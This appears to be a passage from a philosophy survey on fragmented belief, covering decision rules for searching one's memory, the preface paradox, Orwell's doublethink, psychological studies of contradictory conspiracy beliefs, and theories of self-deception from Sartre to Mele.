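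Any two of Lewis's three sentences about Princeton are compatible, so comparing beliefs only two at a time would never reveal his mistake. A person with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs to compare, but about 167 billion groups of three. Checking every group of three would take more than five years at a thousand groups a second.

Someone who can't use all their beliefs at once can still use the relevant ones. Egan points out that he doesn't need his beliefs about the layout of New Brunswick while he is driving around Baltimore. If only his Baltimore beliefs are available there, he is doing well for someone with limited powers, but if only his New Brunswick beliefs are available, he is doing very badly. He is unsure whether to call the second case irrational or just unfortunate.

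Elga and Rayo's decision theory can be used to work out when a person should search further. Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Elga and Rayo keep this rule but take the probabilities from the row of the person's access table that fits her present situation. They also treat thinking as an option. When Moriarty offers Watson the bet on a complicated sentence, Watson can accept, refuse or mull it over. If he mulls it over, he can attend to a part of the sentence he hasn't analysed yet, go back to one he has, or dwell on a childhood memory. He should choose the new part if he values money and his current row gives a high probability that he will learn something from it.

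The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true. Suppose Watson is 30 per cent confident that it is true, and is sure that thinking would settle the matter. If he accepts at once, he can expect to gain 0.3 × £100 − £5 = £25. If he thinks first and bets only if the sentence turns out to be true, he can expect to gain 0.3 × £95 = £28.50, minus whatever value he puts on the effort of thinking. Thinking first is worth up to £3.50 to him, even though the bet already looks good.

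We can treat the search for beliefs in other fragments in the same way. Let *q* be the probability that a pause to search would change a person's plan, *s* the time or effort she would save by changing it, and *c* the time or effort the pause takes. She should pause when *q* × *s* is greater than *c*. The table below uses invented numbers to apply this to two earlier cases, the walk to a gym that bad weather has closed and the trip upstairs during the power cut.

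| | Walking to the gym | Going upstairs to the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pause would change the plan (*q*) | 5% | 5% |
| Time saved if it does (*s*) | 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| Expected saving (*q* × *s*) | 2 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Cost of the pause (*c*) | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Is it worth pausing? | yes | no |

With these numbers, the person who walked to the gym should have stopped to think, but the person who went upstairs made no mistake by not stopping, even though they felt foolish afterwards. Elga and Rayo can therefore hold that rationality often requires ordinary people to think in ways that make their minds more unified, without requiring them to know every consequence of what they believe, since some consequences are not worth the time it takes to find them.

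The rule's weak point is the source of *q*. If nothing in a person's active beliefs suggests that she has forgotten something, she will think a pause is pointless. In his comments on the theory, Egan imagines that he has promised to pick up his children from school but is working on the comments instead. Given only the information he is using, he is doing what he should. But he ought to be using the information about the school, and the rule gives no grounds for criticizing his failure to do so. The same problem arises with values. A person who considers only how delicious a cake is may be right to eat it by that standard, but wrong to have left her health out of the decision.

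Treating thought as a choice helps a little here. If Egan's active beliefs allow even a 0.1 per cent chance that he has forgotten something important, and forgetting it would be as bad as wasting ten hours, then pausing to check is worth up to 36 seconds of his time, so a ten-second look at the calendar is rational. If his active beliefs allow no chance that he has forgotten anything important, he should keep working, according to the theory.

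Elga and Rayo's rule also leads to a regress, which they acknowledge but leave for further work. Estimating *q* and *s* takes time too, so a person would have to decide whether to make the estimate, and then whether to make that decision. At some point she has to just pick something. The problem may be less serious if the rule is a standard for judging Watson's choices and not a calculation he has to perform. Elga and Rayo interpret it this way for other reasons. A habit of checking the calendar could meet such a standard, though the theory doesn't include an account of how anyone should acquire good habits.

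### Would a more powerful mind be better off unified?

The arguments so far excuse fragmentation in limited minds without showing that it benefits anyone. In *Seeing and believing*, Egan argues that some minds are better off fragmented however much processing power they have, because of the way they form beliefs. He rejects the tempting view that a mind with unlimited memory and speed would have no reason to keep its beliefs apart. On that view, searching would take such a mind no effort, so *c* would be zero and it would be worth searching whenever there was any chance of improving a decision.

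A simple case shows how this could be true. A rower knows that her oar is straight. She is built so that she immediately believes whatever she seems to see, and she can't prevent this or undo it by reflection. When she dips the oar in the water, it looks bent. If her mind is unified, and what she sees overrides what she believed before, she might reason as follows:

1. The oar is bent where it enters the water.
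2. It was straight a moment ago, so water bends wood.
3. The boat is made of wood and sits in the water, so the hull must be bending too.
4. The boat is not safe.

Only the belief about the oar came from a faulty source, but she now also has a false theory about wood and a reason to abandon her trip. More processing power would make things worse, since she would draw more false conclusions, and faster.

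Now suppose that her mind is fragmented. Her belief that the oar is bent guides little besides what she says when asked to describe what she sees. Another fragment, in which she still believes the oar is straight, guides her rowing. Egan calls this a quarantine. She still has a false belief, but it does not spread to her other beliefs, and she keeps the well-supported belief where she needs it.

It would be even better if the rower believed only that the oar is straight and *looks* bent. Egan can agree, because he compares only the states available to her. Given how she forms beliefs, unifying them would mean unifying them around a mistake. So his argument supports fragmentation for minds that form beliefs automatically, sometimes wrongly, and can't correct them in time. A mind that could withhold belief until it had checked would not need to keep new beliefs separate from the rest, and doing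 so would only bring back the disadvantages of disunity.

According to Elga and Rayo, Egan suggests that human perception may make fragmentation practically indispensable. There is some evidence for Egan's premise that people believe things automatically, although it comes from reading rather than seeing. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, participants read a fictional police report in which some details were labelled as false. Distracted participants recommended shorter prison sentences when the false details favoured the accused, and longer ones when they were incriminating. Because the false details influenced these decisions, the experiment gives little support to the idea that fragmentation quarantines false beliefs.

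Familiar illusions are a problem for Egan's premise. In *Believing in Perceiving*, Quilty-Dunn notes that they seem to count against an old theory that perceptual experience includes beliefs, since people who know about an illusion believe the opposite of what they see. A rower whose oar looks bent in the water would still bet that it is straight. Egan could reply that she also believes, in another fragment, that it is bent. But the less that belief guides what she thinks and does, the less reason there is to call it a belief, and the less harm it could have done if it weren't kept apart from her other beliefs. Egan's argument works best for mistakes that people don't recognize at once.

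A unified mind can allow for the fact that some errors are worse than others, so that fact does not show that beliefs should be kept separate. Egan mentions that it can be better to act as if a predator is nearby even when the evidence suggests otherwise, because being eaten is far worse than running from nothing. Suppose an animal thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a predator is nearby, and being eaten is a thousand times as bad as a needless run. The expected harm from staying is then twenty times the harm from running, so the animal should run while remaining 98 per cent sure that nothing is there.

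### Sceptics outside the seminar room

In Egan's other example, the problematic belief comes from a philosophy class rather than from faulty perception. A student becomes convinced that there is no free will, that nothing causes anything, or that we should not form beliefs by induction (expecting the future to resemble the past). She can't keep such a conclusion in mind and still decide what to do. Egan suggests that it may be rational for her to let the philosophical belief guide what she argues in the seminar and let her ordinary beliefs guide how she plays billiards afterwards.

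Here separation protects her ability to act, but not obviously the truth of her beliefs, so the example defends her actions more convincingly than her beliefs. If her arguments against causation are good, she plays billiards relying on a view that her own evidence refutes. If they are bad, her success at billiards might have helped her to see that, but separation stops her from using it as evidence. She may instead only accept the sceptical conclusion, in Stalnaker's sense of treating it as true for a purpose, in which case her beliefs were never divided.

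Egan says it isn't clear whether the standards that apply here are practical or concern only evidence, but he thinks some comparisons are easy. If the evidence strongly supports *P*, it is better to believe *P* in one fragment and suspend judgement in another than to believe in every fragment that *P* is false. It also seems better for a well-supported belief to be available for more purposes, although the sceptical student may be an exception. We can't measure how available a belief is by counting the fragments that contain it, because one fragment may guide far more of a person's life than another.

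Few philosophers have written about these questions. Egan names Cristina Borgoni and Seth Yalcin among those who have, both in chapters of *The fragmented mind*. Egan refers readers to Yalcin for more on whether unity is always better.

### The author who expects to be wrong

In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, inconsistent beliefs seem rational even though the person notices the inconsistency. Lai gives the example of Anna, who has written a history book after years of study and has good reason to believe every claim in it. Knowing that she is fallible, she writes in the preface that at least one claim in the book is false. She seems right to believe this too, but her beliefs can't all be true.

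Lai argues that Anna has no rational inconsistent beliefs, whether or not her mind is unified. If it is fragmented, the demand that all her beliefs be consistent does not apply to her, because it applies only to a single system of belief. If it is unified, she is aware of every claim and its justification at once, so she has no reason to think any of them is false. Lai compares the unified Anna to someone who has written a two-sentence book and remembers both sentences and the evidence for them. It would be absurd for that writer to add a preface admitting to an error.

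The obvious objection is that a perfect memory would not make Anna's sources more reliable. Suppose her book makes 300 claims, and her evidence for each makes it 99 per cent likely to be true, independently of the others. The probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so she should be about 95 per cent sure that the book contains an error. She can work this out even with every claim and all her evidence in view. By the same calculation, the two-sentence book has a 98 per cent chance of being free of errors because it makes only two claims, not because its author can remember them both.

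Lai considers the reply that evidence Anna has never come across might count against her claims. He answers that if such possibilities mattered, we could not even rationally believe that the room we just left still has furniture in it, since a very skilled thief might have emptied it. But Anna's doubt rests on the ordinary fact that long history books like hers usually contain mistakes. This gives her a good reason to expect an error somewhere in the book, but only a very slight reason to doubt any particular claim.

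Lai concludes that a fragmented Anna's beliefs "remain consistent" because the demand for consistency does not apply to her. But a person can be exempt from a rule and still do what it forbids. By Lewis's rule, Anna believes each claim in the book and also believes that one of them is false, and these beliefs are inconsistent even if no single fragment contains them all. If one fragment contains all 300 claims, it also implies that the book has no errors, so Anna would believe that too, unlike most authors of long books.

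Pillin (2026), in *Fragmented Justification*, objects to such solutions for a different reason. They explain how an author can have inconsistent beliefs without believing an outright contradiction, but not why it is rational for her to be divided in this way. The author seems rational because she has good evidence for everything she says, and these solutions give that evidence too small a role. Pillin therefore proposes that justification is itself fragmented, so the same evidence can justify a claim relative to one fragment but not another. She applies this to her own preface, where she writes that her dissertation will contain an error and that she justifiably believes every claim in it.

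In the non-probabilistic version of her theory, each fragment has its own ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. With such a ranking, evidence *E* is usually said to justify a claim *A* if *A* is true in all the most plausible worlds where *E* is true. The same evidence can therefore justify different claims in fragments with different rankings. For example, the most plausible worlds might be ones where an author's sources are right while she is writing a chapter, but ones where a book of this length contains a mistake while she is writing the preface.

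Whether this makes the author rational depends on whether she has a good reason to change her ranking between the chapter and the preface. Pillin says that fragments can differ in the information available, the person's perspective or focus, and her practical goals. It makes sense for justification to depend on the available information, but it is harder to see how it could depend on goals, since wanting to finish a chapter is not evidence that its sources are reliable. Pillin says her theory is not meant to rationalize mistakes, and she proposes precautionary norms that limit fragmentation. But the calculation about Anna's 300 claims shows that a single set of probabilities can explain why both the chapters and the preface are reasonable, so the preface paradox does not force us to accept fragmented justification.

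Pillin's other main example is a climate scientist who forms beliefs from computer simulations and ends up with good evidence for two conflicting hypotheses. Pillin thinks it makes no sense for the scientist to suspend judgement or drop one hypothesis, which would be the standard advice. He argues that keeping both in separate fragments can be the better strategy, even by the standards of evidence. This is a stronger claim than saying that the scientist's limitations excuse her. A more cautious description is that she accepts each hypothesis while working with the simulation that supports it, and believes neither without qualification.

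A scientist who keeps two conflicting hypotheses separate can run into trouble when she has to act. If one implies that the sea will rise by half a metre and the other that it will rise by a metre, she can use both in her research, but a town that asks for her advice can build its sea wall to only one height. Pillin accepts that fragmentation can cause serious problems for practical decisions, and discusses how a person might then recombine her beliefs.

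## Is doublethink a case of fragmented belief?

In George Orwell's novel *1984* (1949), members of the ruling Party practice what Orwell called "doublethink", holding contradictory beliefs because the Party demands it. The climate scientist, by contrast, keeps two conflicting hypotheses because she has good evidence for each. Psychologists now use "doublethink" for a tendency to accept contradictory claims. Fragmentation can explain how contradictory beliefs coexist in one mind, but not how anyone could recall them and set them aside at will.

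### What Orwell describes

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party announces that it will cut the weekly chocolate ration from thirty grammes to twenty. The next day, a broadcast describes demonstrations thanking the leader, Big Brother, for raising the ration to twenty. Winston Smith sees that everyone in his canteen accepts this. His neighbour Parsons is too stupid to notice anything wrong. Syme, a clever linguist, accepts it "in some more complex way, involving doublethink".

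In doublethink, a person accepts two contradictory beliefs while knowing that they conflict, as Syme does when he believes both that the ration fell and that it rose. A doublethinker can also forget a fact when it becomes inconvenient, recall it when he needs it, and then forget it again. Winston's colleagues at the Ministry of Truth need this ability because they must remember the old figure to find the newspapers that mention it, and afterwards forget that they altered anything. A doublethinker also both knows and does not know that he is doing all this. According to Orwell, the process has to be conscious to be precise enough, and unconscious to avoid a feeling of guilt.

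The strangest part of doublethink is forgetting the act of forgetting. O'Brien, a senior official, shows Winston a photograph that proves the Party lied, burns it, and says he does not remember it. Winston could cope with a lie, but he feels helpless because O'Brien may really have forgotten the photograph, and forgotten that he forgot it.

Party members learn a simpler habit, crimestop, as children. It is the ability to stop short, as if by instinct, before a dangerous thought. People who have it fail to grasp analogies, misunderstand simple arguments against the Party, and feel bored or repelled by any thinking that might lead to heresy. Orwell calls it "protective stupidity". In prison, Winston practises by telling himself that the Party says ice is heavier than water, and then trying not to see the arguments against it. He finds this hard because he has to use logic delicately one moment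 and overlook the crudest errors the next.

### Syme and Lewis

Lewis's confusion about the streets of Princeton has only the first of these parts.

| | Lewis | A doublethinker |
|---|---|---|
| Are his beliefs contradictory? | yes | yes |
| Does he know that they conflict? | not at first | yes |
| What determines which belief is active? | where he is and what he is doing | what he needs to believe at the time |
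| What happens when he compares them? | he changes his mind | he goes on believing both |
| Does he have a motive for keeping both? | no | yes |

Fragmentation can allow for some of the differences. Syme could have one fragment in which the ration fell, another in which it rose, and a third containing the belief "I believe both." The third fragment is consistent, because it is about what Syme believes and not about chocolate. So a person with fragmented beliefs can know that they conflict. But the theory does not explain why Syme, unlike Lewis, keeps both beliefs once he has noticed the conflict, so we have to add a motive, such as fear or loyalty.

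The skill of recalling things when they are needed is harder to explain. An access table could pair altering records with the belief that the ration used to be thirty grammes, and attending rallies with the belief that it has just gone up. If the office and the rally always bring up the right belief, Syme is like Lewis with his street and his railroad, and needs no special skill. But O'Brien forgets the photograph seconds after burning it, in the same room and conversation. Something in him must have recognized the memory as dangerous, which required knowing what the photograph proved. Jean-Paul Sartre raised a similar difficulty about self-deception, which Donald Davidson tried to avoid by dividing the mind.

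Crimestop does not even require contradictory beliefs. Someone can know that the ration was thirty grammes last week and is twenty this week without doing the subtraction. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, the mind also stops searching early, but because it already has an answer, whereas someone using crimestop stops to avoid the conclusion the thought is leading to. They can do this without knowing the conclusion if they learn to avoid a whole topic, such as last week's rations. They then also lose every harmless thought about rations, which may be why the habit makes people stupid.

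### Other ways to describe a doublethinker

Perhaps Syme is just lying. In a police state, people have good reason to say the ration rose whatever they believe, and Winston himself hides his opinions for much of the novel. A better test is whether the official belief guides Syme's thinking when nobody is watching. If he privately concludes from the supposed increase that the economy must be growing, he is doing more than lying. Private plans for less chocolate wouldn't settle the matter, because a lying Syme and a fragmented Syme might both make them.

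Syme might instead switch quickly between two consistent sets of beliefs. Orwell's talk of forgetting, recalling and forgetting again suggests this, and the unified picture allows it. Like Lewis in Egan's story, Syme has no new evidence to prompt the changes, though he does have a motive. But if he can recall the true figure without looking it up, he must have kept it somewhere while he believed the false one. Once we add to the unified picture a store of beliefs not currently in use, and a rule for when they come back, we have more or less described fragments.

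Many ordinary citizens are better described as having low confidence in both stories. After years of reading altered newspapers, a person may have no idea what the ration used to be. She could reasonably think it 40 per cent likely that the ration rose, 40 per cent likely that it fell, and 20 per cent likely that it stayed the same. She would hesitate if asked about it, unlike the Party's keenest members. One man in the canteen would gladly denounce anyone who said the ration had been thirty grammes.

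O'Brien's remarks about astronomy suggest that he accepts some claims for a purpose without believing them. He tells Winston that the stars are bits of fire a few kilometres away, then adds that for navigation or predicting eclipses it is convenient to assume that they are millions of kilometres away. If he only assumes this, his beliefs may be consistent. But if he relies on the stars being distant whenever a mistake would sink a ship, he has many of the dispositions of someone who believes that they are. It then looks more as if he only pretends that the stars are near.

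We know that Party members in the novel hold contradictory beliefs because Orwell tells us so, but researchers have to rule out other descriptions before they can say the same of real people.

### Dead and alive

Most of the research on contradictory belief concerns conspiracy theories. In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked 137 psychology students at a British university to rate their agreement with various theories on a seven-point scale. Several theories concerned Princess Diana, who died in a car crash in 1997. Students who agreed more strongly that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her also tended to agree more strongly that she had faked her own death. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between agreeing that she had faked her death and agreeing that rogue secret agents had murdered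 her was only 0.15, which could fairly easily be due to chance.

In a second study, 102 students answered questions about Osama bin Laden within six weeks of the announcement that American forces had killed him. Belief that he was already dead before the raid correlated at 0.21 with belief that he was still alive. Once Wood and colleagues controlled for whether students thought the American government was hiding something, belief in one theory no longer helped to predict belief in the other. They concluded that distrust of the authorities makes both theories seem more credible. This explanation is quite unlike fragmentation, because it requires a single belief to be active throughout and to support both theories.

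The second study's measure averaged ratings of agreement with each theory and of how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering it was. The researchers left out how interesting the theories were because two rival theories can be equally interesting. But the same problem applies to two of the ratings they included, since a detective can find two rival theories equally plausible and equally worth considering.

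A more general problem is that a positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both theories. Imagine that 100 people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that Diana was murdered and that she faked her death. Eighty of them think she died in an accident and answer 1 to both. Ten give murder a 4 and the faked death a 2, and another ten do the reverse. Nobody agrees with both theories, and among the last twenty people the correlation is −1. But across all 100 it is about +0.52, because most people rate both theories low.

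Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, found this pattern in four new studies with 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. They asked participants whether they believed the official account of an event, and how far they agreed with two conflicting conspiracy theories about it. Combining the studies gave these correlations between the two theories:

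| Group | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| People who believed the official account | 0.43 |
| People who rejected the official account | −0.13 |
| People who rejected it, in cases where one theory has someone dead and the other alive | −0.25 |

In the first study, the 224 people who rejected the official account of Diana's death rated murder 3.68 out of 5 on average, and the faked death only 1.31. There were exceptions, such as the Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change. Among them, those who agreed more that humans do not cause it also agreed more that it does not exist (a correlation of 0.33).

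The negative correlations are weaker evidence of consistent thinking than they look. People often reject an official account because they find an alternative convincing, so few people who reject it rate both alternatives low. Excluding people who rate both low lowers the correlation, even if belief in one theory has no effect on belief in the other. Still, van Prooijen and colleagues are clearly right that the original correlation does not show that people believe both theories.

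### Counting people who agree with both

A better approach is to count the people who agree with both theories. Miller (2020), in *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?*, found that 34 per cent of respondents thought it probably or definitely true both that China had deliberately released the virus as a weapon and that China had released it by accident. Fifteen per cent thought the same of both an accidental release by China and an accidental release by the United States. These numbers are substantial, although some respondents may have agreed with both statements about China to express the single belief that China was to blame.

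In *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019) suspected that the usual survey questions let people interpret the theories in ways that avoid contradiction. They distinguished theories that cannot both be true, such as that Diana is dead and that she is alive, from theories that only seem unlikely to be true together. For example, two groups accused of killing her might have cooperated.

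The most recent study finds much more inconsistency than van Prooijen and colleagues did. Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, reanalysed eight studies with 8,590 participants, including the four from 2023. They converted each rating into a probability, so that on a five-point scale 1 becomes 0, 3 becomes 0.5 and 5 becomes 1. If two theories can't both be true, their probabilities *a* and *b* must not add up to more than 1. When they do, the person's incoherence is

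(*a* + *b* − 1)/√2,

which is 0.71 for someone who strongly agrees with both. The measure does not count low confidence in both theories as a mistake, since both may be false.

Of the participants who scored above the midpoint on belief in conspiracies, 58 per cent broke the rule for at least one pair of theories, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. But a person can break the rule without agreeing with both theories. Answers of 4 to one theory and 3 to the other convert to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 1.25, although the person agrees with only the first theory and is undecided about the second. This helps to explain why Miani and colleagues find so much incoherence even though they report that, on average, fewer than 3 per cent of participants in the 2023 studies agreed with both theories. Also, people who reject every theory can't break the rule, even if their thinking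 is confused.

To deal with that last problem, they had 469 Americans read invented stories and give explicit probabilities for two explanations shown together. In one story, a girl disappears during ski school and returns three days later. Some participants judged two conspiratorial explanations: that her father had secretly held her to misuse public funds, and that she had escaped from forced child labour. Others judged two accidents, a fall from a cliff and an avalanche, or a single explanation and its denial.

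People who were more inclined to believe in conspiracies more often gave two conspiratorial explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, and their totals exceeded 100 by more. This link did not appear for two accidental explanations. When people rated an explanation and its denial, those more inclined to believe in conspiracies were more likely to give probabilities that didn't add up to 100 per cent, but their errors were no larger. Miani and colleagues infer that a suspicious view of the world makes several conspiracies seem likely at once, and that believers also check their answers less carefully for consistency.

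The example about the girl isn't ideal because the explanations could both be true. An avalanche could have swept her off a cliff, and her father could have hidden her after she escaped from forced labour. The results for an explanation and its denial don't have this problem. They are also hard to attribute to fragmentation, because participants had both statements in front of them and didn't need to combine beliefs from different situations.

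### A questionnaire for doublethink

Some people may tolerate contradictions regardless of the subject. *Thinking Inconsistently* (Petrović and Žeželj, 2021) presents a questionnaire to measure this tendency, called proneness to doublethink, and tests it in two studies in Serbia, with 240 and 167 participants. Researchers can also ask people to rate pairs of conflicting statements and count the pairs in which someone agrees with both. *Consistently Inconsistent* (Petrović, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, gives the example of a person who thinks voting should be compulsory for everyone and also that some people should not be allowed to vote.

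The dissertation reports a study of 306 people in which high scores were associated with paranormal, pseudoscientific and conspiratorial beliefs. In three further studies with 741 participants, the scores helped predict belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories even after Petrović controlled for other signs of superficial thinking. In a study of 385 people, the scores did not predict whether participants ignored medical advice or used alternative medicine.

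High scorers also rely more on intuition, do worse at syllogisms, and are worse at spotting inconsistencies, which two studies with 234 and 315 participants confirmed. This makes them quite unlike Orwell's doublethinkers, because in the novel the people who understand most are the most deluded, and doublethink takes great mental control. The questionnaire seems to measure something closer to Parsons's failure to notice than to Syme's skill.

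Inattention only partly explains doublethink, however. In three experiments with 1,071 participants, Petrović trained people to notice contradictions, asked them to reconcile incompatible beliefs, or made them compare their own conflicting answers. None of this reduced doublethink. She then interviewed 15 people, who knew their beliefs were contradictory but saw nothing wrong with that and rationalized the contradictions.

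If high scorers' beliefs were simply fragmented, as Lewis's were, comparing their answers should have led at least some of them to change their minds. They may not have regarded their beliefs as strictly contradictory, despite what they said in the interviews. The person with views on voting might mean that everyone who is fit to vote should be required to, in which case she expressed one consistent opinion badly.

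### Looking for fragments in a survey

A survey normally records what people say in a single situation, while they are filling in a form. That gives us only one row of an access table, and we would need at least two to detect fragmentation.

Researchers could learn more by also asking about the two claims together. Miani and colleagues mention one such question, "Do you believe Osama bin Laden is both dead and alive?" By Lewis's rule, a person with fragmented beliefs could agree with each half separately but would reject the whole. Someone who used the scale carelessly, or who agreed with each claim only in the sense of finding it plausible, would answer the same way. Repeating the questions would help identify the careless respondents, and asking for explicit probabilities would help identify those who only found the claims plausible.

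A better test would keep the claims the same and change the setting. One group could read about bin Laden's poor health and then judge whether he died before the raid, and read about secret prisons and then judge whether he is still alive. Another group could read both texts before answering both questions. If people confidently agreed with each claim in its own setting, but were surprised and revised their answers when the two came together, the result would look much like Lewis's confusion. The texts might still be persuading people each time, so researchers would also have to show that participants held both beliefs before reading. Paying participants for correct answers would make it less likely that they were only professing a belief.

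## Can a person keep beliefs apart on purpose?

Accidents of memory and circumstance explain most fragments. Lewis did not choose to have two maps of Princeton, and the firefighters did not choose to keep what they knew about back-burns separate from the rest of their knowledge. Orwell's doublethinkers are supposed to keep beliefs apart at will, but according to a well-known argument, nobody can deliberately maintain such a compartment in their own mind.

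Suppose a shopkeeper knows that only she and her brother can open the shop's safe. She also knows that someone other than her opened it last night and took the money. Together these beliefs imply that her brother took it, which she can't bear to think. She doesn't want to give up either belief, because she needs the first to decide who will lock up and the second to claim on her insurance. So she tries to keep both but never bring them together. The argument that she will fail goes as follows:

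1. To keep the two beliefs apart reliably, something in her mind must recognize when they are about to meet, and prevent it.
2. To recognize this, it must represent both beliefs and why they matter together. Otherwise it would have no reason to separate this pair rather than any other.
3. Anything that represents both beliefs and what they jointly imply has already brought them together.
4. So whatever guards the boundary already has the conclusion that the boundary was meant to keep out.

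This shows only that some part of her has combined the beliefs. To conclude that she herself believes her brother is a thief, we must also assume that she knows whatever the guard knows. If we deny that, something must keep the guard's knowledge from the rest of her mind, which seems to require a second guard, then a third.

### Sartre's censor

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre argued that dividing the mind does not explain how people deceive themselves. An ordinary liar knows the truth and hides it from someone else, but a person who lies to herself must know the truth that she hides from herself. Sigmund Freud's theory seems to avoid this problem by placing a censor between the unconscious and the conscious mind. The censor blocks unacceptable wishes, so the conscious mind is more like the victim of a lie than a liar.

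Sartre replied that, as psychoanalysts themselves observe, patients often become evasive or break off treatment just as the analyst gets close to the truth. He asked which part of the patient is resisting. He thought it could not be the conscious self, which can only guess at the truth as the analyst does, or the repressed wish, which is pushing to be expressed. That leaves the censor, which can resist at the right moment only if it understands the analyst's questions and knows what it is hiding. It also lets through hunger and other permitted desires, so it must be able to tell them from forbidden ones. Sartre concluded that the censor has to be aware of a wish in order not to be aware of it, so Freud had only moved the self-deception to a smaller part of the mind.

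Sartre is right that a selective censor needs information about what it selects, but his assumption that it also needs awareness is less convincing. A vending machine rejects foreign coins without being aware of them. In his later work, Freud also attributed much of a patient's resistance to an unconscious part of the self. We could describe such a patient with an access table, in which the hidden fact is available for dodging the analyst's questions but not for answering them. On this description, some process in the patient still uses the hidden fact and the question together.

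### Davidson and Pears on divided minds

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, accepted that both beliefs are in the mind but denied that the person has to consider them together. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), he asked how a wish can cause a belief without giving the person any reason to think it true. This kind of influence is ordinary between two people. If you grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into your garden, your wish causes her visit, but it is not her reason for coming. Davidson proposed that the same can happen within one mind if it has parts that are each fairly rational, and if a mental state in one part can cause a state in another without being a reason for it. He did not think the parts had to be independent agents.

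Davidson's example in *Deception and Division* (1985) is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos knows the examiner and trusts his own charm, but he sees that the evidence as a whole points to another failure. Because this thought is painful, he comes to believe he will pass. Davidson argues that a boundary in Carlos's mind cuts off the principle that we should believe what all our evidence supports. Carlos accepts that principle but doesn't apply it here. In the strongest cases, the unwelcome belief causes and sustains the welcome one, so Carlos's expectation that he will fail keeps him persuading himself that he will pass. Like Lewis, Davidson distinguished believing two contradictory things from believing their conjunction.

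If a wish can simply cause a boundary, nobody has to guard it. But Davidson also held that a self-deceiver does something intentionally, even if she only turns her attention away from the evidence. Carlos must then have some idea of which evidence to avoid, and the guard argument applies to that idea. Davidson called the boundaries conceptual aids for describing irrationality coherently, and said that people don't discover them by introspection. His theory therefore describes what a divided mind would be like but explains little about how anyone could keep it divided.

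The British philosopher David Pears went further in *Motivated Irrationality* (1984). He suggested that a subsystem can form around the wish for a comforting belief. This subsystem knows that the main system would reject the belief if it noticed how irrational the belief was, so it prevents the main system from noticing. Pears accepted that such a guard knows the truth, but he avoided Sartre's conclusion by separating what the subsystem knows from what the person knows. The drawback is that his account puts a second agent, with its own plans, inside the person. It is also unclear why this agent, which already knows the truth, should care what the rest of the person believes.

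### Self-deception without a deceiver

Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, thinks that ordinary self-deception needs neither a subsystem nor two contradictory beliefs. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), he argues that it is enough for a person to come to believe *p* when *p* is false, her wishes bias how she treats the evidence, this bias leads her to believe *p* in the usual way, and her evidence supports the opposite more strongly. She need never have believed the opposite or intended to fool herself.

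The shopkeeper could meet these conditions by dwelling on her brother's kindness, searching hard for signs of a burglar, and not asking about his debts. Mele draws on psychological theories according to which people test beliefs in a way that avoids the mistakes they would find most costly. Let *p* be the probability that her brother is guilty, *a* the cost to her of suspecting him if he is innocent, and *b* the cost of trusting him if he is guilty. Suspicion then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and trust an expected cost of *pb*, so suspicion is cheaper only when

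*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If wrongly suspecting him would be nine times as bad as wrongly trusting him, the shopkeeper will want to be more than 90 per cent sure before she suspects him. An insurance investigator with the same evidence, but facing different consequences for a mistake, might suspect him much sooner. Neither needs a guard. The shopkeeper doesn't have to do this calculation, because her feelings may affect how readily she accepts each explanation.

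Mele's account fits many real cases better than Davidson's or Pears's, because it doesn't require the person to know the truth first. But it avoids the guard argument by having the person revise a belief to suit herself instead of compartmentalizing. If the sister's two premises are both true, her brother is guilty, so to go on trusting him she must come to doubt one of them. She might decide that a locksmith kept a key, or that she miscounted the money. Compartmentalizing would have left both beliefs intact and available for their separate uses.

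### Guards that know less

The first two steps of the argument assume that keeping beliefs apart requires something that watches for danger and understands it. People can do it in simpler ways, but each has a drawback.

The simplest method is a habit of changing the subject. If thinking about the missing money makes the shopkeeper uneasy, she may learn to turn to something else whenever the unease starts, much as Orwell's Party members learn crimestop. In *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* (1988), the philosopher Mark Johnston argued that wishes can produce comforting beliefs through a blind mechanism, which he called a "mental tropism" after the way plants turn towards light. Such a mechanism can respond to a feeling without any understanding of the inference. But if she grows uneasy because she partly realizes that her brother is guilty, something in her has already combined the premises.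 If the whole topic makes her uneasy, she will avoid even the thoughts she needs for her insurance claim.

Separate surroundings can keep two beliefs apart even if she never senses that they are dangerous together. She could deal with the insurance only at her office and with the keys only at home. The experiments on firefighters and on renewal suggest that people often use what they learned in one setting only in that setting. But because this method doesn't involve recognizing the danger, nothing protects her when she has to state on the insurance form who has keys to the safe.

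She might instead adopt a rule, such as "never discuss the safe with family". She only has to recognize the topic to follow it, so someone who learned the rule from a parent could follow it without knowing its purpose. But whoever chose the rule to protect the brother had to know that purpose. The rule also covers only the topics it mentions, so she might still work out the truth from her brother's new car and the date he bought it.

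She could also arrange things once and then forget doing it. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin's *Exploring the Possibility of Self-Deception in Belief* (1988) describes a woman who wants to miss an unpleasant meeting several months away. She writes a later date in her diary, expecting her bad memory to make her forget the real one, and when the time comes she sincerely believes the wrong date. She knew the truth and the plan when she wrote the entry, but no part of her has to know either afterwards. This is the best counterexample to the guard argument, because it replaces a permanent guard with a single act. It works only if she forgets, which she can't do on command, and if nobody mentions the right date.

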